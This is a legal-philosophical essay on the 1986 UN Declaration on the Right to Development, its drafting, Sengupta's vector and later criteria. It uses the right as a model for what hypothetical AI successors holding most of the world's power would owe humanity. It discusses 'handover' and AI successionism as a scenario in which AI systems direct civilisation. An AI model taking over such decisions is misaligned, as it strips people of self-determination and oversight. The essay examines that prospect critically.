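# The right to development in international law as a model for humanity's claim alongside AI successors

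## What is the right to development, and why ask whether humanity could claim it?

The right to development is a human right set out mainly in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). It entitles every person and every people to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. States have the main responsibility for creating the national and international conditions that make this possible. Subedi's introductory note for the United Nations, also titled *Declaration on the Right to Development*, reports that scholars and states contest the right's content, nature and legal status.

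The powerful parties considered in the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development were states. Suppose AI systems came to exceed humans in ability and hold most of the world's power and resources. Would these AI successors owe humanity only survival, or also continuing development that humans direct themselves?

The smaller answer is a static reserve, a fixed, protected endowment that lets humanity survive but gives it no claim to grow beyond it. The larger answer is open-ended development, in which human life keeps improving in directions humans choose, with no ceiling fixed in advance. Many possible futures fall between the two. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes one that people in the AI industry discuss as "handover", in which humans become "comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction is no longer ours to decide". People in that future might grow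 healthier and richer every year, so they would not be living on a static reserve. But they would not have open-ended development either, because something else would be choosing the direction. The question therefore has two parts, whether human life may keep improving and who chooses its direction, and even a generous answer to the first does not settle the second.

### Why this right and not another

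Other human rights, such as the rights to life and to an adequate standard of living, look simpler to apply to humanity alongside AI successors, but adequacy is a threshold. The successors could largely meet both rights by keeping every human alive, fed, housed and in good health, and they could do that indefinitely in a well-run reserve.

The right to development concerns a process with no set endpoint. In the Declaration, the General Assembly described development as aiming at "the constant improvement of the well-being of the entire population", based on people's active, free and meaningful participation and a fair distribution of the benefits. This makes it at least a suitable right to claim if the worry is that humanity will be comfortable but stop progressing. Whether anyone could hold a government to it is a separate question.

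OHCHR's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Right to Development* (2016), a fact sheet from the UN's human rights office, describes the right as belonging to all peoples collectively as well as to all individuals. That suits humanity's case, because much of what people could lose under AI successors, such as the right to decide where a civilisation goes next, does not belong to any one person.

Weaker parties have also pressed this right against stronger ones. People usually bring human rights claims against their own state. Subedi reads the Declaration as also allowing states to bring such claims against other states and possibly against the international community. Smaller groups have used the right too, among them the Endorois, a community of roughly 60,000 people in Kenya. Global Issues' *The right to development* (2026) recounts that they lost their pastures to a game reserve after being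 excluded from the decision to create it.

Humanity would need this last feature most, but it has the least secure legal basis. The General Assembly placed primary responsibility for a people's development on that people's own state. It described what outsiders owe more loosely, as cooperation, and Subedi concedes that the text does not specify unequivocally which obligations follow from the right. Humanity's position alongside AI successors would be closer to that of a poor country making demands on rich ones, where the law imposes few clear duties, than to that of a citizen making demands on a government.

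### What holding such a right involves

Lawyers and philosophers mostly analyse rights with a scheme that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld worked out in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* describes it as by far the most widely followed account of the form that rights take. Its central element is the claim-right. A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, an employee has a claim-right to her wages, and her employer is the duty-bearer, who must pay them. Some claim-rights need no contract and have many duty-bearers. A child's right against abuse, for example, puts a duty on every other person.

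In this definition, the duty is owed to the person who holds the right. An employer owes wages to the employee, and wrongs her by not paying for work she has done. A donor who feeds a stranger may stop next week without wronging him. Global Issues reports that UN officials make the same distinction when they insist that the right to development is not about charity. The distinction matters for AI successors because benevolent ones might give humans everything they could want, for centuries, without humans having a claim-right to any of it.

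Hohfeld distinguished claims from other positions that people also call rights, including immunities. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the ability to change her rights and duties. Under the US Constitution, for example, Congress cannot impose a religious duty on citizens, however large the majority. If AI successors controlled lawmaking, a claim alone would last only as long as they chose to leave it in place, so humanity would also want an immunity protecting it.

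A collective right is one that a group holds, or that its members hold jointly, and that no member holds separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* illustrates the joint version with a city full of dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too slight to oblige the authorities to build them. The combined interest of all the pedestrians may be enough, in which case they jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone. They don't need a constitution, leader or shared culture to hold it, only a shared interest. Other philosophers think of a right-holding group as a single entity with its own standing, like a corporation, which makes it harder to say whether humanity qualifies.

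The usual example of a group right is self-determination, the right of a people to decide its political status and pursue its own economic, social and cultural development. This right is not reducible to each member's freedom to run his or her own life. In the Declaration's first article, the UN General Assembly said that the right to development implies the full realisation of self-determination, including a people's sovereignty over its natural wealth and resources. Without that link, a government or an AI system could claim to satisfy the right to development by delivering good outcomes to people who had no part in choosing them.

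The Declaration states what members of the General Assembly support but, unlike a treaty, does not bind states by its own force. OHCHR acknowledges that it is not in itself legally binding, but points out that many of its provisions have roots in texts that are, such as the UN Charter and the two international covenants on human rights. The draft International Covenant on the Right to Development of 2023 would be a treaty, but states have not adopted it. *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese diplomat, Sun Lei, was still calling for progress on a convention at the Declaration's fortieth-anniversary meeting in New York in September 2026. The right that humanity would use as a model is therefore partly an aspiration, even between states.

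### Succession as a hypothesis

No AI system holds most of the world's resources, and people who think about the prospect disagree about whether it will happen and whether it would be good. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, lists whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor as one point of dispute, and treats it as a question of both forecasts and values. The two are separate, since someone can expect AI to become humanity's successor and dread it.

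The lab employee whom Teslo quotes at the start of her essay is in roughly that position. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. Elon Musk has predicted for over a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the remark from an Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

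Others welcome the idea. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, holds that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it even if the machines displace them from existence. Journalists have begun to call this view "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger camp that rejects replacement by separate machines but wants transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers, to take over from the biological species. These posthumans are not AI successors in the sense defined above, but they would make it much harder to say who "humanity" is.

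In November 2026, according to Mills, executives at rival companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Self-determination is also a legal term applied to peoples, though Amodei was making a political point. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI have also warned against a handover or a loss of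 human control.

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI at all. Nobody has to settle that argument before asking what AI successors would owe humanity if succession happened, and a person who thinks succession is unlikely can answer as well as one who expects it soon.

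The drafters of the legal texts did not have AI successors in mind. Among the obstacles to development that the UN General Assembly named in 1986 were colonialism, apartheid, foreign occupation and threats of war, all things that people do to other people. At the anniversary meeting forty years later, Secretary-General António Guterres warned, in Zhang's account, that AI could improve lives or drive exclusion and division. That concern is about how humans share the benefits of a technology among themselves. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a legal paper on whether AI systems could be persons in law, raises the more basic difficulty that people built law to govern human conduct, and that it might not remain sovereign over entities that reason and act far beyond human capacity.

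### What the analogy has to match

Since no text covers the case of AI successors, any argument about it from the right to development has to be by analogy. Such an argument starts from a duty that people already accept and tries to show that a new case shares the features that produce that duty. Other similarities are not enough. A boss owes an employee wages because they have a contract. A stranger who made no such contract owes the employee no wages, even if he is as rich as the boss and lives next door to him.

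The ordinary analysis of rights provides the features to compare between peoples and humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts rights by, among other things, who has them, what they concern and why the holder has them. Hohfeld's scheme adds who owes the duty. An analogy must therefore match the holder, the content, the duty-bearer and the ground of the duty.

Persons and peoples hold the existing right. A people is one group among others, usually with institutions that can speak for it, whereas humanity has no government and has never had to assert a right against an outsider. The example of the pedestrians in traffic suggests that a shared interest might be enough for a group to hold a right without such institutions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival theory, on which holding a right means being able to exercise a choice. Adina Preda, a philosopher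 in that tradition, concludes that only groups with collective procedures for making decisions can have rights.

The content of the right has to be improvement that people help direct, or the analogy supports a claim only to the reserve. But the UN General Assembly called for, among other things, more rapid development in developing countries and equality of opportunity between nations, which both suggest catching up. Humans could not expect to catch up with systems that exceed them in every ability. If the content carries over, it probably means improvement measured against humanity's own past, not against what the richer party has.

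States are the main duty-bearers, and unusually, each is also a potential claimant. They recognise one another as equals in law, sit in the same assembly and can expect to need one another's cooperation. AI successors would not have joined any such arrangement. It is also unclear whether they would be agents capable of owing duties, or very powerful machinery whose owners or makers would owe those duties.

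The ground of a right is the reason another party has a duty to the holder. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues, in an influential account summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a right exists when an interest of the holder is reason enough to place another party under a duty. Human interests in health, freedom and a future worth having would be no weaker if the other party were artificial, so on Raz's account some of the ground plausibly applies to AI successors too. But states also have duties because they pledged in the UN Charter to cooperate, and many poorer countries also cite the wrongs that richer ones did them under colonial rule. AI successors would have made no pledge, and they might not have wronged humanity either, if humans had willingly handed over control.

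A mismatch matters more in some of these places than in others. If humanity cannot hold the right as a group, each living person might still hold a right, though not one to steer a civilisation. If the right covers only survival, humans still have a claim-right, but a static reserve would satisfy it. If nobody bears the duty, or nothing grounds it, humans might still live very well under AI successors, but nobody would owe them that life.

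## Where did the 1986 Declaration come from, and what does it say?

UN members accepted a loose duty to help one another develop four decades before the General Assembly called development a right. Under article 55 of the 1945 UN Charter, the organisation promotes "conditions of economic progress and development", and in article 56 its members pledged "to take joint and separate action" to that end. Subedi traces the foundations of the Declaration to these two articles. They fall well short of a claim-right, because they do not specify how much any member must do or who could complain if it did nothing.

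European powers had earlier justified colonial expansion by promising to develop the peoples they ruled, and the League of Nations and later the UN ran territories on the same promise. Plath, in *Kéba M’Bayes Arbeitspapier über das Recht auf Entwicklung* (2018), describes how developing countries took up the promise in the 1960s and demanded development as their right. Humanity would similarly have to claim that AI successors owe it the benefits they offer.

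The newly independent states also wanted outsiders to leave their resources alone. In resolution 1803 of 1962, on permanent sovereignty over natural resources, the General Assembly required states to use that sovereignty in the interest of "national development and of the well-being of the people". The principle is mainly defensive. It keeps a people's land, oil and minerals under its control, but it doesn't oblige anyone to help a people that has no oil.

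### M'Baye's proposal and the new economic order

By 1966, UN delegates were speaking of a "right to development" as an argument about trade policy. Plath credits Kéba M'Baye, then president of Senegal's supreme court, with first presenting it as a human right, in a lecture in Strasbourg in July 1972. M'Baye started from the right to life, which he thought must include each person's claim to have their basic economic needs met. Because he combined this claim with a demand that rich countries reform the international system, the right belongs to both persons and peoples.

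M'Baye made his case at greater length in a working paper for a UNESCO meeting of experts in Paris, which United Nations records date to June 1978. He argued that the colonial division of labour had continued after independence, with poor countries still exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods at world prices they could not influence. Meanwhile, the superpowers supplied them with plenty of weapons and used aid to secure their loyalty. He wanted to replace this kind of aid with a legal system of distributive justice, in which poor countries would receive support because they had a claim to it.

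His moral argument rested on responsibility and solidarity. He thought former colonial powers should repair the harm they had done, which he called "a matter of elementary justice". He also held powerful states responsible for the results of their present conduct, because they steered world affairs to their own advantage through institutions in which the countries most affected had little say. Solidarity mattered more to him than either kind of responsibility. He thought that to be human was to be free and to accept the freedom of others, and that people should gradually widen the circle of those with whom they felt they belonged.

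These grounds would apply unevenly to AI successors. Successors that had never harmed humanity would have nothing to repair. The argument from present control fits much better, since by definition they would hold most of the power and their decisions would shape human lives. It is hardest to judge whether the argument from solidarity applies, because M'Baye derived it from an account of what it is to be human.

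M'Baye was also writing during a political campaign. The UN had grown from 51 members in 1945 to 144 in 1975, mostly through decolonisation, and developing countries now had a majority in the General Assembly. In May 1974 they used that majority to pass a declaration and a programme of action for a New International Economic Order. The plan would have rewritten the rules of world trade in their favour, given them a larger role in running international institutions and turned the Assembly into something like a legislature, but Western industrial states blocked nearly all of it.

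As the campaign stalled, its supporters took its demands to the UN's human rights bodies. In February 1977 the Commission on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council later replaced, asked for a study of the right to development. That December the General Assembly endorsed the new economic order as a condition for protecting human rights effectively. The right was therefore tied to an economic programme from the start, and many Western governments opposed the right partly because they opposed the programme. In October 1981 President Reagan withdrew the United States from negotiations on the new order.

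Before the 1986 Declaration, African states included the right to development in article 22 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981), which Subedi identifies as the right's first legal recognition. The article gives the right to peoples and places a duty on states, individually or collectively, to ensure it.

### What the drafters disagreed about

A resolution of March 1981 set up the group that drafted the Declaration, with 15 experts appointed from governments, according to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group of governmental experts* (1982). The experts came from the United States, the Soviet Union, France, India, Cuba, Senegal and nine other countries. They held nine sessions between 1981 and 1984 without finishing a text.

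Money was one source of disagreement. The American expert, sociologist Peter L. Berger, complained in a November 1981 paper that developing countries simply wanted to use the right to extract aid from others. According to Plath, M'Baye had wanted to move away from a system that relied on aid. But a duty to redistribute might cost a rich country about as much as a duty to give aid, so the distinction understandably did not move Berger.

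The working papers show what the supporters gave up. In 1983 the group asked two experts to combine the proposals into one text, which appears in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Report of the Working Group of Governmental Experts* (1983). The members did not think the text reflected all their positions, and they agreed only provisionally on parts of the preamble, but it is still a useful record of what was under discussion three years before the vote.

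The 1983 text described the new economic order as "an essential element" for the full enjoyment of human rights, and one article called for measures towards it "as a matter of priority". The final version dropped that article, and its preamble says only that efforts to promote human rights should go together with efforts to establish such an order. The 1983 text also said it was essential to provide developing countries with "effective international assistance". The 1986 Declaration changed this to "effective international co-operation", which commits rich countries to less.

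The 1983 preamble also said that money saved through disarmament should help in "bridging the gap" between developed and developing economies. The Assembly dropped those words but kept the idea of spending the money on development, especially in developing countries. Catching up is still implicit in other parts of the Declaration, but it is not the stated measure of success. That helps humanity's claim, because humans could not expect to catch up with AI successors.

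Plath concludes that the industrial countries diluted the right until it contained neither a specific entitlement to support nor concrete duties for donors. They also tried to slow the process. A summary record of the UN Commission on Human Rights (1985) shows that in March of that year France asked to postpone action on a draft resolution connected with the Declaration, arguing that the text needed more analysis. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan supported the request, while East Germany and Bulgaria opposed it. The Commission sent the unfinished papers to the General Assembly that month. The Assembly's Third Committee, which handles human rights, completed the text in 1986.

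### The vote of 4 December 1986

The UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Ninety-Seventh Meeting* (1986) lists 146 states in favour of the Declaration and one, the United States, against. Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom abstained. The Assembly had asked delegations to explain each vote only once where possible, in committee or in the full meeting. Of the nine states that did not vote in favour, only the four Nordic ones explained their votes in the full meeting.

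Finland's delegate spoke for all four. He said they would go on supporting developing countries, but they thought human rights existed mainly to protect a person against oppression by the state. If development became a human right that states could invoke, governments might use it to weaken that protection. The four countries rejected the phrase "human rights of peoples" and any suggestion that a country had to reach a certain level of development, or wait for a new economic order, before individuals could have their rights. They would have accepted the Declaration as a whole if the Assembly had first voted separately on four passages, including article 1.

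Norway had most of the same misgivings but voted in favour, hoping the right would evolve in a better direction. Its delegate worried that governments would cite sovereignty, national unity or threats of war to excuse abuses. France also voted in favour and accepted that human rights have a collective side, but its delegate called the wording about peoples "clumsy and inelegant". Colombia's delegate was much warmer, describing the result as virtually a consensus. He said it was strange that the few countries holding out were those most inclined to protest about violations elsewhere.

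The Nordic worry would remain if humanity held the right. Some person or institution would have to speak for humanity in dealing with AI successors, and could claim that individuals must give way for the sake of everyone's development.

The United States gave no reason for its vote at the meeting. Berger's paper and Reagan's rejection of the new economic order give some indication of its attitude. In the U.S. delegation's *Explanation of Vote* at the UN Human Rights Council (2014), Ambassador Keith Harper still mentioned "long-standing concerns about the notion of the right to development", but a statement made 28 years later is weak evidence of the country's reasons in 1986.

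States also agreed less than the 146 votes for the Declaration suggest. A few minutes later the Assembly voted 133 to 11, with 12 abstentions, to adopt a second resolution, called "Right to development", which Pakistan had proposed. Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Portugal voted against it, though they had just voted for the Declaration. Many Western states evidently supported the right in general terms but not what other states wanted to do with it.

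### The ten articles

Article 1 defines the right as an entitlement to "participate in, contribute to, and enjoy" development. The 1983 text used the same three verbs but applied them to a peaceful political, social and economic order. In the version that the UN General Assembly adopted, they apply to development itself. Enjoying development means sharing in its benefits, contributing means helping to produce them, and participating means taking part in the process, which on a natural reading includes its decisions. If AI successors kept people in ever greater comfort, those people would be enjoying development but might not be contributing to it or participating in it.

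The second paragraph of article 1 links the right to development to self-determination and to "full sovereignty" over natural wealth and resources. This sovereignty is subject to the two 1966 international covenants on human rights. Under article 1 of each covenant, peoples must respect their obligations from international economic cooperation, and nobody may deprive a people of its own means of subsistence. The subsistence rule is the nearest thing in these texts to a static reserve, since it protects what a people needs to survive. Sovereignty over resources is a much larger entitlement, because a people that controls its resources can decide what to build with them. Humanity would lack much of that entitlement from the start if AI successors already held most of the world's resources.

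Under article 2, the human person is the "central subject of development", and all human beings share responsibility for it. The third paragraph, the most important for the question of open-ended development, says that states have "the right and the duty" to make national policies aimed at "the constant improvement of the well-being" of the whole population and of each individual. The conditions about participation and fair distribution apply to these policies too.

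In 1983 this phrase about constant improvement was only in the preamble. The corresponding article required policies that would lead to "the realization of potentialities of each human being" and to the population's well-being. That goal could conceivably be reached, at least if human potential has a limit, whereas constant improvement has no end point. By 1986 the drafters had put constant improvement in the operative articles, which set out what states must or should do.

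However, the duty is weaker than the phrase sounds. States must have policies that *aim* at improvement, so a government whose people become poorer in a recession has not necessarily broken it. The paragraph concerns a state's policies for its own population. It also gives states a right alongside the duty, the sort of thing that worried the Nordic delegations. On the other hand, the improvement has to reach all individuals as well as the population as a whole, so a rising average would not be enough.

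Articles 3 and 4 cover states' obligations beyond their borders. States have the main responsibility for conditions for development at home and abroad. They also have a duty to "co-operate with each other in ensuring development and eliminating obstacles to development", and a duty to formulate international development policies. Developing countries need "sustained action" to develop more rapidly, but the Assembly set no amounts or deadlines and did not identify which states should act first. These are duties in Hohfeld's terms, but the duty to cooperate is most naturally one that states owe to other states. It is much less clear that a poor person, or a people without a state, could claim anything under it.

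In article 5 the Assembly called on states to eliminate massive violations of human rights, such as those resulting from apartheid, colonialism, foreign occupation and the refusal to recognise self-determination. Under article 6 all human rights are indivisible and deserve equal attention, and states should remove obstacles to development caused by failure to observe civil and political rights. Article 6 partly answers the Nordic objection, as does a passage in the preamble under which promoting some rights cannot justify denying others. Article 7 is about peace and disarmament.

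Under Article 8, each state is to ensure, within its borders, equal opportunity in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing, employment and a fair distribution of income. It is also to ensure that women have an active role in development. States "should encourage popular participation in all spheres"; the 1983 drafters had gone further and written of a "right to popular participation". Under Article 9, the parts of the right must be interpreted together, and no state, group or person may use the Declaration to justify violating other human rights.

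Finally, under article 10, states should take steps to ensure "the full exercise and progressive enhancement of the right to development". "Progressive enhancement" probably refers to strengthening the right over time, through policies and legislation, and not to human welfare directly, although on its own it looks like another promise of unlimited growth. The 1983 text suggests this narrower reading. Its last article called for the "further codification and progressive development" of the right as "a principle of international law", and international lawyers use "progressive development" for extending the law into areas it does not yet cover. The drafters removed the reference to international law and changed "development" to "enhancement". Article 2 is therefore a better basis for a claim to open-ended development.

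### What legal force the Declaration has

The Declaration does not bind states by its own force because, under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations on most subjects. The Assembly can bind members on some internal matters, such as the budget.

An Assembly declaration can still affect the law indirectly. A practice can bind states as custom, without a treaty, when they generally follow it and accept that the law requires it. A declaration can be evidence of that acceptance. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that the value of this evidence depends on a resolution's content and the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it.

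By that test the Declaration is mixed evidence. It passed by an enormous majority, and some of its content, such as self-determination, is binding anyway through the two covenants. But much of the rest lists things that states "should" do, and the drafters, deliberately or not, left out the one phrase that called the right a principle of international law. Several of the countries that would have had to pay for a strong duty of assistance also abstained or voted against, so it would be hard to argue from the vote alone that rich states had accepted such a duty as law. Subedi thinks the right has met the procedural requirements for a new human right, but still classes it as soft law, meaning norms that guide states without binding them.

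Later declarations widened support for the right. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, states agreed that it must be fulfilled so as to meet the "developmental and environmental needs of present and future generations". This took account of people who do not exist yet, as any claim on behalf of humanity's long-term future would also have to do. It also set a kind of limit on development, because one generation may not use up what later ones will need. In a separate statement, the United States recorded its opposition to treating development as a right.

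At the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, 171 states, this time including the United States, adopted a declaration by consensus. It reaffirmed the right to development as universal, inalienable and an integral part of fundamental human rights, and added that a lack of development does not justify restricting internationally recognised human rights. The second point was close to the assurance the Nordic countries had wanted in 1986. Like the 1986 Declaration, the Vienna Declaration was not a treaty, and the consensus did not last into the later votes and negotiations.

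The binding law on the right to development is regional. The African Charter is a treaty, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has applied its article on development in disputes. The Arab Charter on Human Rights, also a treaty, includes the right in article 37. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations included it in a 2012 human rights declaration, and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation did so in its 2016 Abu Dhabi Declaration, but neither declaration has the force of a treaty.

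The two regional treaties bind only the African and Arab states that have joined them. The rich industrial countries from which M'Baye wanted repair and solidarity are parties to neither. The right has therefore become binding mainly on its supporters, and much less on the powerful countries whose position most resembles that of AI successors.

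## What is the right a right to?

States that accept the right to development still disagree about what it entitles anyone to. Mussi (2026), in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, attributes the controversy over the right largely to this disagreement and to developed countries' objections to recognising it at all. Lawyers and officials have read the 1986 text in four main ways: as promising a combination of existing human rights, a particular process of development, fair conditions in which people can develop, or rising welfare itself. AI successors could honour one of these promises and ignore the rest, so humanity would need to know which one it was claiming.

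### Four readings of one text

The bundle reading relies on the end of the definition in article 1, where the General Assembly described development as something "in which all human rights and fundamental freedoms can be fully realized". On this view, a government that secures food, schooling, health care, free speech and every other recognised right has fully met the right to development. Mussi considers a similar view, that the right is mostly a framework for interpreting other rights. The bundle reading is the easiest to defend in law, since treaties already contain most of the rights in it. But it would give humanity the least, because AI successors that respected every existing right would owe nothing more.

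The Indian economist Arjun Sengupta, an independent expert reporting to the UN, defended the process reading in *Report of the independent expert on the right to development* (2000). He argued that people have a right to a process that expands their freedom "to improve their well-being and to realize what they value", which is different from a right to the results. The way a country develops therefore matters as much as the results.

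On the conditions reading, people have a right to fair conditions in which to develop themselves. This reading is based on article 3, which makes states responsible for those conditions. Sengupta agreed that states must create the conditions but need not produce the development itself. A government with honest courts and good schools could meet this duty even in a decade when incomes fell. AI successors might similarly have to leave humans the room and means to develop, without having to deliver any particular result.

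Shyami Puvimanasinghe, a UN human rights officer, gives the most generous reading in *Realizing the Transformative Vision of the Declaration on the Right to Development*. She says the right belongs to "all humanity", individually and as peoples, and promises them well-being that keeps improving. This reading is attractive for humanity's case, but it goes further than the 1986 text, which makes constant improvement the aim of states' policies. If rising welfare were the whole content of the right, a drought could violate it even though nobody was responsible. The reading also leaves out participating and contributing, two of the three things article 1 entitles people to do.

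These readings can be combined. In the Endorois case, as Mussi recounts, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights treated the right as both a means and an end, and held that a failure of either process or substance violates it. A community therefore has a complaint if it prospers without having any say, or if it attends every meeting but stays poor.

### Sengupta's vector

Sengupta began by arguing that nobody has a human right to certain kinds of growth, though he accepted that economists call them development. A country's output can rise sharply while inequality widens, wealth becomes concentrated in fewer hands, and health and schooling barely improve. It can also rise while people's civil and political rights remain as poor as before.

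He also thought that meeting rights one at a time was not enough. A government could fulfil the rights to food, education and housing separately, and do so openly and fairly, without a programme in which progress on one supported progress on the others. In his view, people would then have several rights but not the right to development.

To describe the whole he borrowed the word "vector" from mathematics, where it can mean a list of quantities that stay separate instead of being added into one total. The list contains every human right, civil and political as well as economic, social and cultural, together with growth in resources such as consumption, output and employment. Sengupta explained this in words. In symbols it comes to

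D = (R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, g)

where D is the right to development, each R is the extent to which people enjoy one particular right, and g is the growth rate of resources. D improves from one period to the next if

- at least one R rises,
- no R falls and nobody violates any of the rights, and
- resources keep growing.

Sengupta deliberately left weights out of the rule. If some elements rose while others fell, anyone who wanted an overall verdict would have to decide, for example, how many school places make up for a given loss of free speech. He held that human rights do not allow such trades, because all are inviolable and none is more basic than another. Economists apply a similar rule, the Pareto criterion, to people instead of rights. Under that criterion, a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

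Growth fits less neatly into the list. He included *rates* of growth among the elements. Read literally, this means that an economy fails if its growth slows from 3% to 2%, because one element has fallen, even though everyone in it might be better off. He probably did not intend this, since he wrote in the same passage that the combined value of resources must keep increasing at a sustainable rate, and an economy growing at 2% meets that condition. He also allowed consumption, output and employment to offset one another to some extent, which he never allowed for rights.

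Sengupta changed his mind about where growth belongs, or at least about how to express it. In January 2001, *Third report of the independent expert on the right to development* still called growth an integral element of the vector, both as an objective, because it raises living standards, and as a means of paying for everything else. By December, *Quatrième rapport de l'Expert indépendant sur le droit au développement* (2001) included only rights in the vector and made growth part of the programme for achieving them. In all these versions, growth alone is not enough, because some right has to improve too.

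The growth must also be achieved in a way that respects rights. Sengupta required it to reduce disparities, or at least to be equitable, and he wanted the people affected to share in the decisions. He thought a country should accept slower growth if fairness required it.

### An example with three rights

Suppose a country scores, out of 100, how fully its people enjoy three rights: food, education and freedom of information. Suppose also that poor households get a fair share of any growth. The table covers one period and three possible versions of the next. All the numbers are invented.

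| | Food | Education | Information | Growth in income per person | Does the right advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 60 | 50 | | |
| Period 1 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 3% | Yes |
| Period 2, steady course | 78 | 64 | 50 | 2% | Yes |
| Period 2, boom with censorship | 85 | 75 | 40 | 8% | No |
| Period 2, no growth | 78 | 64 | 50 | 0% | No under the 2000 report, yes under the fourth report |

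In the first period only food improves, but nothing gets worse and the economy grows, so the right advances. It advances again on the steady course, although growth has slowed.

In the boom, the government closes critical newspapers and spends its extra revenue on food and schools. Income per person rises about 11%, compared with 5% on the steady course. The average of the three scores is also higher, at about 67 against 64. A planner looking only at income or the average would choose the boom. But the boom fails Sengupta's test, because the information score falls by ten points and, under the test, no gain in food or schooling can make up for that.

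The no-growth version shows why the position of g matters. Two rights improve and none declines, but resources do not grow. This fails the 2000 requirement, which included sustained growth, but meets the one in the fourth report, though Sengupta still expected lasting progress to need growth. It is a further question whether a population with fixed resources could keep improving indefinitely.

Like the boom, benevolent AI successors might give people more food, better schools and much higher incomes but less say. Under Sengupta's test, that exchange would not count as an advance in human development, however large the gains. The test is probably the most useful part of his account for humanity, because it doesn't require showing that people are worse off overall.

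The test has weaknesses, though. It does not rank the boom against the steady course, but shows only that one is an improvement on period 1 and the other is not. In a real country with dozens of rights to monitor, at least one will decline in most years, so a strict reader would find hardly any progress anywhere. The scores are also totals for a whole population, so one region could go hungry while the national food score rose. Sengupta's separate demands for equity and non-discrimination would rule that out, but it could not be detected from the scores.

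The second condition has a more serious ambiguity, because it covers both rights that deteriorate and rights that someone violates. If a government had banned opposition newspapers for fifty years, its information score would be low but steady, so nothing would have deteriorated. Yet Sengupta wrote in his sixth United Nations report, *Implementing the right to development in the current global context* (2004), that violating any one right violates the right to development as a whole. By that standard, the government would be in breach every year, even if the country's schools and clinics were improving. Humanity would need the stricter standard, because a test for deterioration alone would record no loss if people had handed their main decisions to AI successors before measurement began.

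Sengupta admitted in the same report that there was no adequate consensus on how to measure this, so he relied on ordinary social and economic statistics. These show whether goods such as medicine and schooling are available, but are much less useful for judging whether people get them fairly and can take part in decisions about them.

### The task force's definition

In 2004 the UN tried again to make the right measurable and set up a high-level task force of five independent experts. According to the United Nations' *rtd at a glance*, the task force's job was to advise the Working Group on the Right to Development, where governments discuss the subject. The task force's main product was the United Nations' *Right to development criteria and operational sub-criteria* (2010).

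The task force defined the right in two parts. Peoples and individuals have a right to the constant improvement of their well-being. They also have a right to a national and global environment that enables just, participatory and people-centred development that respects all human rights. This definition combines the welfare and conditions readings, and it includes the process reading by describing the kind of development the environment has to enable.

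It then divided the right into three attributes: comprehensive and human-centred development policy, participatory human rights processes, and social justice in development. It gave each attribute criteria, and divided those into sub-criteria with indicators. One criterion for policy is constant improvement in socio-economic well-being, and its indicators include life expectancy, child mortality and school completion rates. The criteria for participation include access to information, effective remedies and a real part for all countries in international decisions. For social justice, the task force asked whether people share the benefits and burdens of development fairly, using income inequality as one measure.

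These indicators are much easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful participation". The task force also looked beyond national borders, at trade, finance and access to technology, where a poor country's prospects often depend on others' decisions. That wider scope would matter for humanity too. But a list of indicators doesn't settle how to judge a country that gains on some and loses on others, which Sengupta's test was designed to do.

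The Working Group took up the criteria in April 2010, with Sengupta in the chair, according to a United Nations record. Two years later, delegations were still discussing whether to evaluate the criteria against the 1986 Declaration, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on the Right to Development* (2012). OHCHR later drew on the work in official guidance explaining that states have obligations at three levels: in their domestic policies, in policies that reach beyond their borders, and in what they do together through partnerships.

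### Is the right redundant or too vague?

Critics can argue that the right to development adds nothing if it is only a bundle of existing rights. If it is something more, its supporters have to explain what else it includes, and their explanations tend to be vague. The title of Jaakko Kuosmanen's 2015 article on the right's justification and function, *Repackaging human rights*, fairly describes the first objection.

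Several government delegations asked Sengupta at the Working Group's first session in September 2000 what "value added" the right to development had. In his third report he conceded that the question would be legitimate if the right were merely the sum of other rights. He answered that it requires governments to realise rights together, taking account of how each affects the rest, now and later.

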